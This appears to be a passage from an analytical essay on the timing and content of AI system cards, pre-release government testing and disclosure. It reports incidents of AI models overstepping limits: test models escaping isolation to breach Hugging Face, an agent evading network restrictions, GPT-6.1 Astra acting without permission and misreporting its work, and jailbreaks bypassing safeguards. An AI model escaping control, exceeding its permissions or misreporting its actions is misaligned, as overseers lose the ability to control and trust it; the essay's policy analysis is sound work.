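After a commenter challenged them, the two added a prominent correction. They now thought Pro was "probably just fancy scaffolding" on top of Thinking. Scaffolding is software around a model that organises its work. They also acknowledged that Pro versions had lacked cards since at least o3-pro in June 2025 and that others had noticed this before them. In the comments, Mahajan's side conceded that "SOTA model" was probably the wrong term and suggested "SOTA system".

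They did not withdraw the complaint. OpenAI charges much more for Pro and lists it as a separate model, so it evidently believes the extra computing power makes a difference. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 doubles down on safety as competition heats up* confirms that developers could select GPT-5.4 Pro separately in the API and ChatGPT offered it on the Pro and Enterprise plans. If a system card should cover the whole system, as the name implies, it is odd to leave out the strongest way of running it.

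#### OpenAI's reasoning

When OpenAI launched o3-pro, it referred readers to the o3 card for "full safety details" because both used the same underlying model. The commenter who challenged Mahajan found no equally explicit statement for the later Pro models, but thought the same logic applied. A customer can roughly imitate Pro by asking the ordinary model a question many times and having a model pick the best answer. A developer therefore has to make the ordinary model safe even when people do this, and if it succeeds, its own Pro version should be safe too.

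Some of OpenAI's tests do allow repeated attempts. In the simulated network attacks in the GPT-5.4 Thinking card, OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 trials. That is arguably more generous than the Pro setting, where the model has to choose one answer without a grader to show which attempt worked. But OpenAI also warns in the card that its results are a lower bound, and that longer runs or different scaffolding could reveal more capability.

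OpenAI has not always relied on the ordinary model's results alone, either. In the GPT-5 card, it explained that parallel computing could raise scores on some evaluations and that GPT-5 Thinking was already close to the "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk. It therefore ran its biology tests separately on the Pro version and decided to treat the model as High with or without the parallel setting.

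Much the same reason applied to GPT-5.2. OpenAI again described its models as "on the cusp" of being able to help a novice cause severe biological harm, but Mahajan and a co-author could find no safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI may have tested it without publishing the scores. OpenAI had at least classed GPT-5.2 Thinking as High and applied the corresponding safeguards, so a higher score for Pro would not have changed that classification.

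The argument was riskier for o3-pro. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the High threshold in all three of its risk categories, so a stronger setting could in principle have crossed that threshold. OpenAI told customers in its launch announcement that expert reviewers preferred o3-pro to o3 in every category tested.

#### What separate tests found

The GPT-5.5 card, which OpenAI published seven weeks after releasing GPT-5.4 Pro, is clearer. OpenAI calls GPT-5.5's safety results "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro's, and says it tests Pro separately where the Pro setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed.

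Without separate scores for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, a reader might miss how much better Pro did on some tests. On a test of biochemistry knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored 32.32 per cent, barely above GPT-5.4 Thinking's 30.97, while Pro scored 39.26. On a test of the practical laboratory knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, experts working together set a baseline of 80 per cent. GPT-5.5 fell short of it when OpenAI did not count refusals as correct answers, and Pro narrowly passed it with 81.67 per cent.

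Neither result changed OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had planned to investigate further if the biochemistry score jumped by 30 per cent, and it already classed GPT-5.5 as High for biology. So OpenAI was probably right that the ordinary model's card led to the correct safeguards for Pro, at least in this case. Mahajan and the co-author were right that an ordinary model's card can understate the capabilities of the model a Pro subscriber gets. A sentence or two explaining how the tests covered Pro, as in the GPT-5.5 card, would have answered much of their complaint about GPT-5.4.

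According to its card for an update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI was by August 2026 running everyday safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting, which most people use, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit. That is sensible, although the highest reasoning setting is not necessarily the same as running several attempts in parallel.

### Updates under the same name

A developer can also change how a model behaves for existing users without releasing a new model or changing the name. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI announced improvements to how GPT-4o saved memories and solved science and math problems. Four days later it reported that it had reversed the latest update because the model had become overly agreeable, and it explained the failure in blog posts. That June it withdrew a new version of o4-mini within a week, after its automated monitoring detected an increase in flagged content.

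OpenAI treated a later update as a separate release. When it changed GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026, it published a new card. OpenAI labels the July and August versions by month in that card because some of its products were still using the July versions. Without the month, a reader could easily apply the August results to the July versions.

### The definition used from here on

Under SB 53, California's law on frontier models, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The EU's AI Act refers to "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Calling a model "experimental" doesn't exempt it under either definition, though a genuine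 test with outside evaluators would fall outside California's.

From here on, "release" means the first day a developer publicly offers a model to people outside the company for their own use, whatever the label, the price or the number of people who qualify. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore released on 25 March 2025, and its first card was 22 days late. Gemini 4 Argon was released on 30 September 2026, even though Google restricted access.

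This definition excludes internal deployment, early access for testers and partners, and unannounced trials such as Quasar. People can use a model in these ways before the lag begins, but developers rarely publish the dates. The definition also excludes updates under an existing name, unless the developer presents them as a new release. A Pro version needs no separate card if the developer states which card covers it and why. GPT-5.5 Pro meets that condition, and o3-pro barely does. GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro do not appear to meet it. GPT-4.1, for which OpenAI published no card, counts as a release whether or not it was a frontier model.

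## What review and disclosure before release are meant to achieve

Whether Google's 22-day lag with Gemini 2.5 Pro did any harm depends on who needed the information and what they would have done with it. A hospital choosing a model, an official preparing for new kinds of cyberattack and an academic checking a test may all want the same results. The official can't wait months for them as the academic can, but may not need a public document, because the developer can share its results privately.

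### Testing, outside testing, reporting and publishing

A developer can test a new model, let outsiders test it, report on it to a government in confidence, and publish the results. Each can happen without the others, but people often fail to distinguish them when they argue about late system cards.

The developer's own tests usually come first, because only the developer has every version of the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. It requires a safety review before the model moves from one stage to the next, though nobody outside the company has to read the results.

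Outside testers can bring methods the developer lacks, but they depend on the developer for access, and their findings may stay private. By May 2026, the US government's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models not yet available to the public.

In confidential reporting, a developer gives officials its own evidence, and the officials need not test anything. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, describes this process under the EU's Code of Practice (CSET, 2025). A company that has signed the code writes a report for each model, justifying its judgement that the risks are acceptable. It has to publish a summary only if the model could pose more risk than others already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Officials may therefore read a full justification that customers never see.

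Publication is the only one of the four that reaches people who have no agreement with the developer and no official position. It is also the one whose date outsiders can most easily establish, which is probably why so much of the argument is about system cards.

### Six purposes and their deadlines

The people who decide whether to release a model need the test results first. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the staff's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. Writing down the case for release makes someone set out reasons that colleagues can challenge, even if the document stays inside the company.

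That document may be needed well before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A report finished on release day comes too late to prevent harm like that of July 2026, when OpenAI models under test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

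Outsiders looking for errors need more time than executives do. They have to find a flaw, convince the developer that it is real, and leave time for the developer to fix the model and retest it. They therefore need the model, or at least a detailed account of the tests, some weeks before release.

Governments need time to repair vulnerable computer systems, warn the people who run them and decide which defenders should get the model early. How much time they need is disputed. A US executive order of June 2026 allows up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says some industry officials had pushed for 14 days. The 30-day limit looks more like a compromise than an estimate of how long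 organizations such as rural hospitals need to secure their networks.

Users and businesses need a system card by the day they choose a model. For the first customers, that is release day. Someone who chooses the model two months after release loses nothing if the card was three weeks late, provided the card is still accurate.

A record for accountability has a looser deadline, because regulators, courts, legislators and journalists often compare what a company knew with what it did long afterwards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". In such a dispute, a document the company wrote before the event is better evidence than one it wrote afterwards. The company also needs to keep earlier versions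 so that readers can spot changes such as Google's removal of "prior to release" from its Gemini 2.5 Pro card.

Researchers can use test results for months, until the developer withdraws the model or better tests replace the old ones. They want enough detail to repeat a test or find flaws in it, so a thorough report in June may be more useful to them than a thin one in March.

| Purpose | Who acts | On what decision | Latest date at which a report still serves it |
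|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplining the release decision | The developer's executives, safety staff and board | Release, delay or add safeguards | Before the decision; before further training if the model could do harm inside the company |
| Finding errors before the public is exposed | Outside testers, then the developer | What to fix and test again | Some weeks before release |
| Giving governments time to prepare | Security and cyber-defence agencies | What to repair, whom to warn, who gets early access | Before release, by as long as the repairs take |
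| Informing users and businesses | Customers and programmers | Whether to use the model, and for what | The day each customer chooses; release day for the first |
| Keeping a record for accountability | Regulators, courts, legislators, journalists | Whether the developer kept its promises and obeyed the law | Before an inquiry, if the developer wrote the record at the time |
| Sharing methods and results | Researchers and other developers | Which tests to trust, repeat or replace | Months after release, while people still use the model and the tests |

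A developer could in principle do everything that has to happen before release in private, by showing its results to its own board, a few outside testers and a government. Of the people in the table, only the first customers clearly need a public document by a fixed day. Publication may still improve the private work, if executives take more care over results they know the public will read.

### The joint tests of late 2024

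In late 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 22 October, and OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December. The American institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarise the work.

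US AISI and UK AISI had access to each model for a limited period and gave the developer their findings before release. They ran separate tests and compared results. The technical report on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) describes how staff first tried their tests on a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for faults that might make the model seem weaker than it was. They then adjusted the prompts and the software around the model, ran the full set and wrote up the results.

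Some tests were plain questions. In others the model worked as an agent, with software tools and a limited number of steps, or an expert watched it work and probed its limits. For o1, the American institute had help from specialists at four other agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA). These were the main scores, in per cent:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best model compared with it | o1 | Best model compared with it |
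|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges (US) | 32.5 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| "Apprentice"-level hacking challenges (UK) | 36 | 29 | 36 | 46 |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57 | 48 | 48 | 49 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66 | 64 | 50 | 67 |
| General reasoning (UK) | 47 | 35 | 57 | 58 |

Neither model performed far better than its rivals. The clearest exception was o1, which solved three cryptography problems in the American hacking challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, Sonnet did worse than human experts on most kinds of question, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the testers gave it specialist software. UK AISI kept its own biology results private.

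The scores are less exact than they look. The institutes compared o1 with the upgraded Sonnet and the same three models they had compared with Sonnet a month earlier. In the November results, none of these four models solved more than 36 per cent of the apprentice-level challenges, but in the December results one of them solved 46 per cent. The four models' best score at improving machine-learning models fell from 57 to 49. The testers may have changed their methods or used different versions of the models. Either way, the shifts are as large as most of the gaps between the models in the table.

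The more useful finding was about safeguards, which the institutes tested only on Sonnet. The American testers got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases using publicly available jailbreaks. UK AISI, which also used jailbreaks of its own, routinely got past them. Anthropic released the model anyway. NIST pointed out that other models had similar weaknesses. The institutes' role was only to advise the developer, and they warned against reading their results as a judgement on whether a model was safe to release.

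The testers also expected users to find more than they had. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the model's first version, which had been released that June, made the same complaint more sharply. Its author inferred that UK AISI had received only very shallow access to that version, and thought users with more time might discover dangerous abilities the testers had missed. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside groups turn down its safety filters.

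The institutes published their Sonnet results on 19 November, 28 days after release, and their o1 results on 18 December, 13 days after. (The technical report on Sonnet gives the release date as 10 October in one place, apparently by mistake.) Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* had already named both institutes and METR as testers. The developers therefore had the findings in time to act on them, but Sonnet's first customers waited four weeks for the governments' account of how easily its safeguards could be bypassed. Google's delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro was shorter, at 22 days.

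### Government testing in the United States in 2026

The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic, which had worked with the centre since 2024, renegotiated their own agreements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

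CAISI seems to have deeper access than the institutes had in 2024. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards. This lets testers measure what a model can do without first finding a jailbreak. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and some of the work can happen in classified settings.

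But all of this is voluntary. Tom's Hardware notes that the centre has no permanent basis in law. A developer can also hand a model over too late, as Google did when it gave UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after release. Giving officials access also doesn't guarantee that the public will learn anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that NIST's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency.

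#### The 30-day window

The White House's June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second route, which deals only with hacking. The NSA's director uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and may work with officials to choose those partners. The aim is to let operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences early.

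The 30 days are counted back from when the partners get access, not from public release, so the government could have the model more than 30 days before the public does. Because the period is "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer two days and still comply. The order explicitly rules out using this scheme to create a compulsory licence or approval for new models.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the scheme could fall short if major developers declined to take part, officials defined covered models too narrowly, or the review was too brief to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models would also be a new target for attackers.

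Outsiders can't easily tell whether any of this has happened. The White House said on 3 August that it had finalised the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measures it would use, or when companies would start (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the White House had still not published the framework as of 10 September.

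There is good reason to keep the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to pass it and attackers could learn from it, but that doesn't explain why the scheme's rules should be secret too. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, with no qualified outsider to catch its mistakes. She suggests that federally funded research centres with security clearance check the standards, and that NIST publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners. Her proposal would let someone outside the agencies find errors while keeping the test questions classified.

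#### A testing centre that stopped publishing

By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but no permanent leader. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) says that it had stopped publishing its research, and that members of Congress had been asking since August why its reports on AI systems had stopped. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften the findings, though others think the arrangement could bring the centre more influence and money. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

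Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through partners. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models and found that they usually answered a question even when they had identified that it might have a harmful use. Such work helps researchers, but it does not replace the centre's own account of a model that people are about to use.

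American government testing in 2026 may therefore be finding errors and giving agencies time to prepare. It does little for customers, and without published results, outsiders can't judge how well it finds errors or helps agencies prepare.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but announced on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done.

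Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* summarises a more detailed report by The Wall Street Journal, which broke the story. In tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking permission, relied on outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It had also improved in being less likely to give up when a task became difficult. Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and staying within limits. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had made the model worse and to keep refining it.

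Internal testing can stop a release without a prior public report, as when OpenAI gave up a planned launch of a flagship model the day before its annual developer conference. That decision is hard to dismiss as a gesture.

The case is weaker evidence that private testing is enough. OpenAI had spent the summer answering for the Hugging Face breach. Days before the announcement, it had paused training and other work involving tools on its most capable models after an agent got around its network restrictions. Mint reports that a model other than GPT-6.1 Astra was responsible, but the publicity may have raised the standard Astra had to meet. A company under less scrutiny might have released a model with the same scores.

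#### What could outsiders have verified?

Outsiders could confirm little except that OpenAI had not released the model. Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that the Journal's report did not identify the evaluations. Without their names, the scores and the pass mark, a reader can't tell whether the model failed narrowly or badly.

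Sceptics can run their own tests on a released model, but they had no access to GPT-6.1 Astra and had to rely on OpenAI's description. This matters even though withholding the model was cautious, because the test results would show what OpenAI considers too risky to release. They would also help outsiders judge GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released that month. UK AISI had found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two older models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations.

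An independent team with access to the model and the test records could have checked the scores and asked whether OpenAI had held earlier models to the same standard. OpenAI has taken a step towards allowing this. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors, which are outside groups given internal access to examine a developer's work. According to ITPro, they can receive unfinished models, source code, and training and evaluation data, and can interview staff, depending on the assessment. Transluce's task is the most relevant to the questions about GPT-6.1 Astra, because it will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

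The terms limit what the public will learn. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's description of them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September.

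Apollo's team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. If the team started in mid-November, it would finish around March 2027. OpenAI published its card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, one day after announcing the programme, so these assessments can hardly have influenced that release.

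## The argument that late publication defeats the purpose

Critics of late system cards object that information published after a release comes too late to affect it. Kevin Bankston, the Oxford researcher Sandra Wachter and Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, all made versions of this case in 2025, after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a card. None of them set it out formally, but it comes down to four premises:

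1. Developers disclose test results to influence the decision to release a model, or to protect people from the effects of that decision.
2. A report published after release cannot influence a decision the developer has already made.
3. Nobody can undo harm that happens before the report comes out.
4. If governments and customers tolerate delay, developers have less reason to test their next model well.

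Premises 1 to 3 are about a model already on the market, and together they imply that a late card for that model has failed to serve its purpose. Premise 4 is about future models, so someone who thinks Google's 22-day lag hurt nobody could still accept premise 4.

### The critics' case

Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that if AI were a car or a plane, nobody would rush it to market and "look into the safety aspects later". She blamed the rush on pressure to be first and best, which she thought was lowering safety standards across the industry. She also said responsible research includes being open about a system's capabilities.

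Croft, who made the comparison with a carmaker and faulty brakes, told TIME that companies have a responsibility to test new technology without making the public part of the experiment. He also asked how much of Google's huge investment in AI was going to public safety and how much to computing power. This implies that a company able to train such a model could have afforded to finish its report on time.

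Bankston was more concerned about competition. Kahn and Nolan reported that when Google published its first card on 16 April, he called it "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency". A week earlier he had argued that companies that couldn't keep even their most basic voluntary promises were clearly releasing models too quickly. He wanted lawmakers to write transparency requirements that companies could not avoid.

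The comparisons with cars and planes imply that Google skipped testing, not just that it published late. A carmaker that crash-tests a new model but publishes the results three weeks after it goes on sale has done something much less serious than one that skips the tests. Google says it did the tests. But for those three weeks, buyers could not have known whether the company had tested, and that is a fair complaint even if Google was telling the truth.

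### Is disclosure mainly about the release decision?

The obvious objection to premise 1 is that people also need a system card to use a model well. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, give an example from outside frontier models. In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, and published a card detailing how it had evaluated the classifier. Until then, online platforms had relied on a few classifiers whose makers revealed very little about how well they worked. Rodriguez and colleagues, who include Margaret Mitchell, whose team first proposed model cards, welcome the card because it gives platforms what they need to use such a system effectively and improve it.

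None of that depends on whether OpenAI was right to release the classifier. A platform that adopted the classifier in January would benefit from the card even if OpenAI had published the card in December. A card published weeks or months late can still serve some of the six purposes of disclosure.

Governments can influence a release without a public card. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI received a request to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Officials who can make such a request can also ask for the test results directly.

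The critics can answer that premise 1 already covers users, because it includes protecting people from the effects of a release. A platform that installed the classifier in the first week without knowing its error rates would have had to guess how far to trust it. This reply shows that a late card fails people who used the model before the card was published. The card may still serve everyone else perfectly well, so "defeats the purpose" is too strong.

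### If the tests came first

Developers usually respond to premise 2 by saying that they tested the model before release. Google said so about Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI about Deep Research. If they are right, the executives who decided to release the model already had the results, and publishing them would have informed only other people.

Outsiders can also take part in testing before release. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company worked with the US government, UK AISI and several private organisations to test that model's safeguards for thousands of hours in total in the weeks before launch. The outside testers' findings could have delayed the launch whether or not anyone published them.

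Critics reply, with good reason, that this defence makes the delay harder to excuse. Either Google released the model too early, before it had finished testing, or it had finished and could have published what it had. Bankston raised both possibilities in April 2025, and it is still unclear from the record when Google ran its dangerous-capability tests. Google may also have completed the tests but needed time to write them up and remove anything that might help an attacker. That is plausible for a long report, but less convincing for the short card that Google published after 22 days, which had no dangerous-capability results.

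#### Decisions after release

A more damaging objection to premise 2 is that developers keep making decisions about a model after releasing it. They adjust its safeguards, widen or restrict access, and change what it refuses to do. Fortune (2026) quotes Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had just joined Anthropic, describing Fable 5's safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch" and hoping the company could tune them over time. A report published after release can still influence such decisions.

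The Fable 5 card did so within two days. Anthropic had disclosed in it that the model would deliberately be less effective when asked for help building frontier AI, such as with training infrastructure or chip design. In *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you’ll never know*, Willison quotes the passage, which says that this safeguard, unlike the model's others, "will not be visible to the user". He credits Jonathon Ready with drawing attention to it.

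After a public outcry, Anthropic announced that it would make the limits visible. Flagged requests would go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and users would see this each time. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that visible safeguards are easier to probe and so take longer to make robust, while hidden ones had allowed it to "ship quickly". The company called this the wrong trade-off and apologised.

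So premise 2 is true of the decision to launch but not of many later decisions. That supports the defenders of late cards, since a card published on day 22 could have caused the same outcry. But Anthropic had designed the limits so that users would not notice them. If its card had come as late as Google's, AI researchers could have received weaker answers for three weeks without knowing why.

### Can a developer undo a release?

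The main objection to premise 3 is that a developer that learns of a danger late can often still prevent more harm, even if the harm already done may be permanent. Most frontier models are hosted, which means that they run on computers controlled by the developer or a cloud company, and customers reach them over the internet. The developer can restrict such a model or switch it off.

Fable 5 is an example of how quickly that can happen. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, together with the less restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June, the company received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using either model. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer. Access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

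Anthropic had published the card on the day of release, so lateness played no part in this. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic says that every other model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often.

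The suspension therefore supports only part of the objection. A developer can withdraw a hosted model within hours and repair its safeguards within weeks, but there is no evidence in this case that a system card would prompt it to do either. In 2025, OpenAI reversed a GPT-4o update and withdrew a version of o4-mini, but neither step was a response to a system card. Google kept Gemini 2.5 Pro available after reporting on 28 April that the model had passed an alert threshold for cyberattacks, though Google's framework called for closer monitoring at that point rather than withdrawal.

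The critics can also point out that switching off a model does not undo what people have already done with it. For example, someone who used the model to find a serious vulnerability on 10 June still knew about it on 13 June.

Withdrawing a released model is also difficult, and developers resist it. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow flaw. It thought that applying the same standard across the industry would essentially stop all new releases. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. A model usually becomes harder to withdraw as more customers build products on it, so a warning is more useful in the first week than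 in the fifth.

#### Models that nobody can recall

The objection fails for open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can't retrieve the copies or force their owners to install a new classifier, so release day is its last chance to act on a test result.

Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was among the models that Anthropic says could reproduce the Fable 5 demonstration. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, lists its coding version as an open-weight model released on 12 June, the day of the order. The US government could have Fable 5 switched off that evening, but no government could have switched off every copy of Kimi.

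Open-weight models do tend to be less capable than hosted ones. On Epoch AI's index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks, Kimi K2.7 Code scores 150.1 and Fable 5 scores 161. That puts Kimi level with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released ten months earlier. Hosted models have often had a given level of ability for months before an open-weight model matches them, so their developers have had time to report on it. This reduces the danger of a late card for an open-weight model but doesn't remove it, because the hosted models' safeguards don't come with the weights.

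### An illustration of how much use comes first

How much a delay matters depends partly on how long people use the model. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the lead on its index between February 2024, when GPT-4 lost first place, and June 2026. They held the lead for a median of 49 days.

Suppose, for illustration, that those 49 days are the period that matters and that people use the model at a steady rate throughout. If the card is 22 days late, 22/49 of that use, or 45 per cent, happens before it is published. A 34-day delay, as with the longer Gemini 2.5 Pro card, raises the share to 69 per cent.

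Use might instead start at zero and grow by the same amount each day. Total use up to any date is then proportional to the square of the number of days since launch, so the shares are (22/49)² and (34/49)², or 20 and 48 per cent. If use peaks at launch and then falls evenly to zero, the shares are much larger.

| Pattern of use over 49 days | Share before a card 22 days late | Share before a card 34 days late |
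|---|---|---|
| Steady | 45% | 69% |
| Growing evenly from zero | 20% | 48% |
| Falling evenly to zero | 70% | 91% |

Even in the pattern most favourable to Google, a fifth of all use takes place before the first card is published. Three weeks is a large part of a typical model's time at the top, though it would be a small part of the years a company spends selling a car. OpenAI took about three months to publish the GPT-4o card, which is longer than a typical model's whole time at the top.

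These figures depend heavily on the choice of 49 days. People don't stop using a model when a rival overtakes it. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the Pro line, on 18 November 2025, 238 days after the first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Over that longer period, a 22-day lag covers 9 per cent of use if use is steady, and less than 1 per cent if it grows evenly from zero.

Google looks worse when measured against a shorter period. Epoch AI's dates imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro led the index for only 22 days, from 25 March until OpenAI released o3 on 16 April. Google published the model's first card that same day, so the model had no card while it led. But Epoch AI counts even statistically insignificant improvements as a change of leader, and it says several leads would be moderately longer if it didn't. It also revises old scores as it adds new benchmarks.

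The calculation also counts all use as equally risky. One attacker in the first week could do more damage than a million people asking for recipes, and it is also possible that nobody was harmed before the Gemini card appeared. These shares don't show how many people would have read a card on 25 March, or whether they would have done anything differently if they had. The numbers are a good reason to doubt that three weeks is obviously too short to matter, but they are not evidence that the delay hurt someone.

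### Would a deadline improve the testing?

The reasoning behind premise 4 is that a company required to publish its results on launch day must finish its tests by then. If it can publish whenever it likes, it can postpone the tests or quietly drop the ones that went badly. Rivals may then do the same, since careful testing takes time. Des Browne, one of the parliamentarians who wrote to Google in August 2025, warned in TIME of "a dangerous race" if leading companies treated their commitments as optional.

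Some evidence suggests that companies adjust their standards to their rivals'. The same week Google published its late card, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework. According to Kahn and Nolan, OpenAI would now consider releasing a model with a "critical risk" if a competitor had already released a similar one. But that change was about how much risk to accept, so it only indirectly supports a claim about late reports.

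Later events don't settle the question either. Google and OpenAI seem to have become more punctual by 2026, but by then journalists, campaigners and parliamentarians had complained loudly about the earlier delays, and governments had begun to legislate. Nobody knows what the companies would have done without that pressure, so their improvement doesn't refute premise 4.

#### The risk of a rushed card

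A deadline could also make cards worse, because a company racing its rivals may prefer a hurried report to a postponed launch. OpenAI published its GPT-5.5 card on launch day in April 2026 with a question about one of its tests unresolved. In that test, the model seemed more likely than its predecessor to pretend to be human and to give overconfident answers. OpenAI suspected false alarms and said it would investigate. Mowshowitz, in *GPT 5.5*, called the card "stingy" compared with Anthropic's and doubted that its tests would have caught new alignment problems.

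Early figures can also be unreliable. Google's first Gemini 2.5 Pro card reported an improvement on image prompts, but by 9 May most of that improvement no longer appeared in the card. A customer who relied on the first figure would have been better off waiting for the second.

In the critics' best reply, Mowshowitz argues that a developer without time to investigate a flawed alignment test has to assume the worst until it has investigated. Readers can make the same assumption, but only if the developer publishes the doubtful result and explains the doubt. Developers already correct their cards after launch, so they don't have to choose between a prompt report and an accurate one.

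Google's delay didn't lead to a very careful card, either. The card it published after 22 days left out the cyber warning, and Google had to replace it within two weeks. A company that can't finish a decent card by launch day can postpone the launch, as Wachter would expect a company making planes to do.

Still, the objection points to a real weakness in arguments about dates, because a developer can meet any deadline with a card that contains little information. Google said it would release a fuller safety report "once per model family", and Bankston similarly worried that versions later adjusted for coding or cybersecurity would get no results of their own, although they can behave very differently from the original. A report on the original model, even if published on time, would be of little use to people using those versions.

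### The objection from same-day cards

If a late card is useless because the developer has already decided to release the model, then a card published on release day is useless for the same reason. On this view, the critics' argument also counts against publishing on release day, which they wanted Google to do and treated as good practice.

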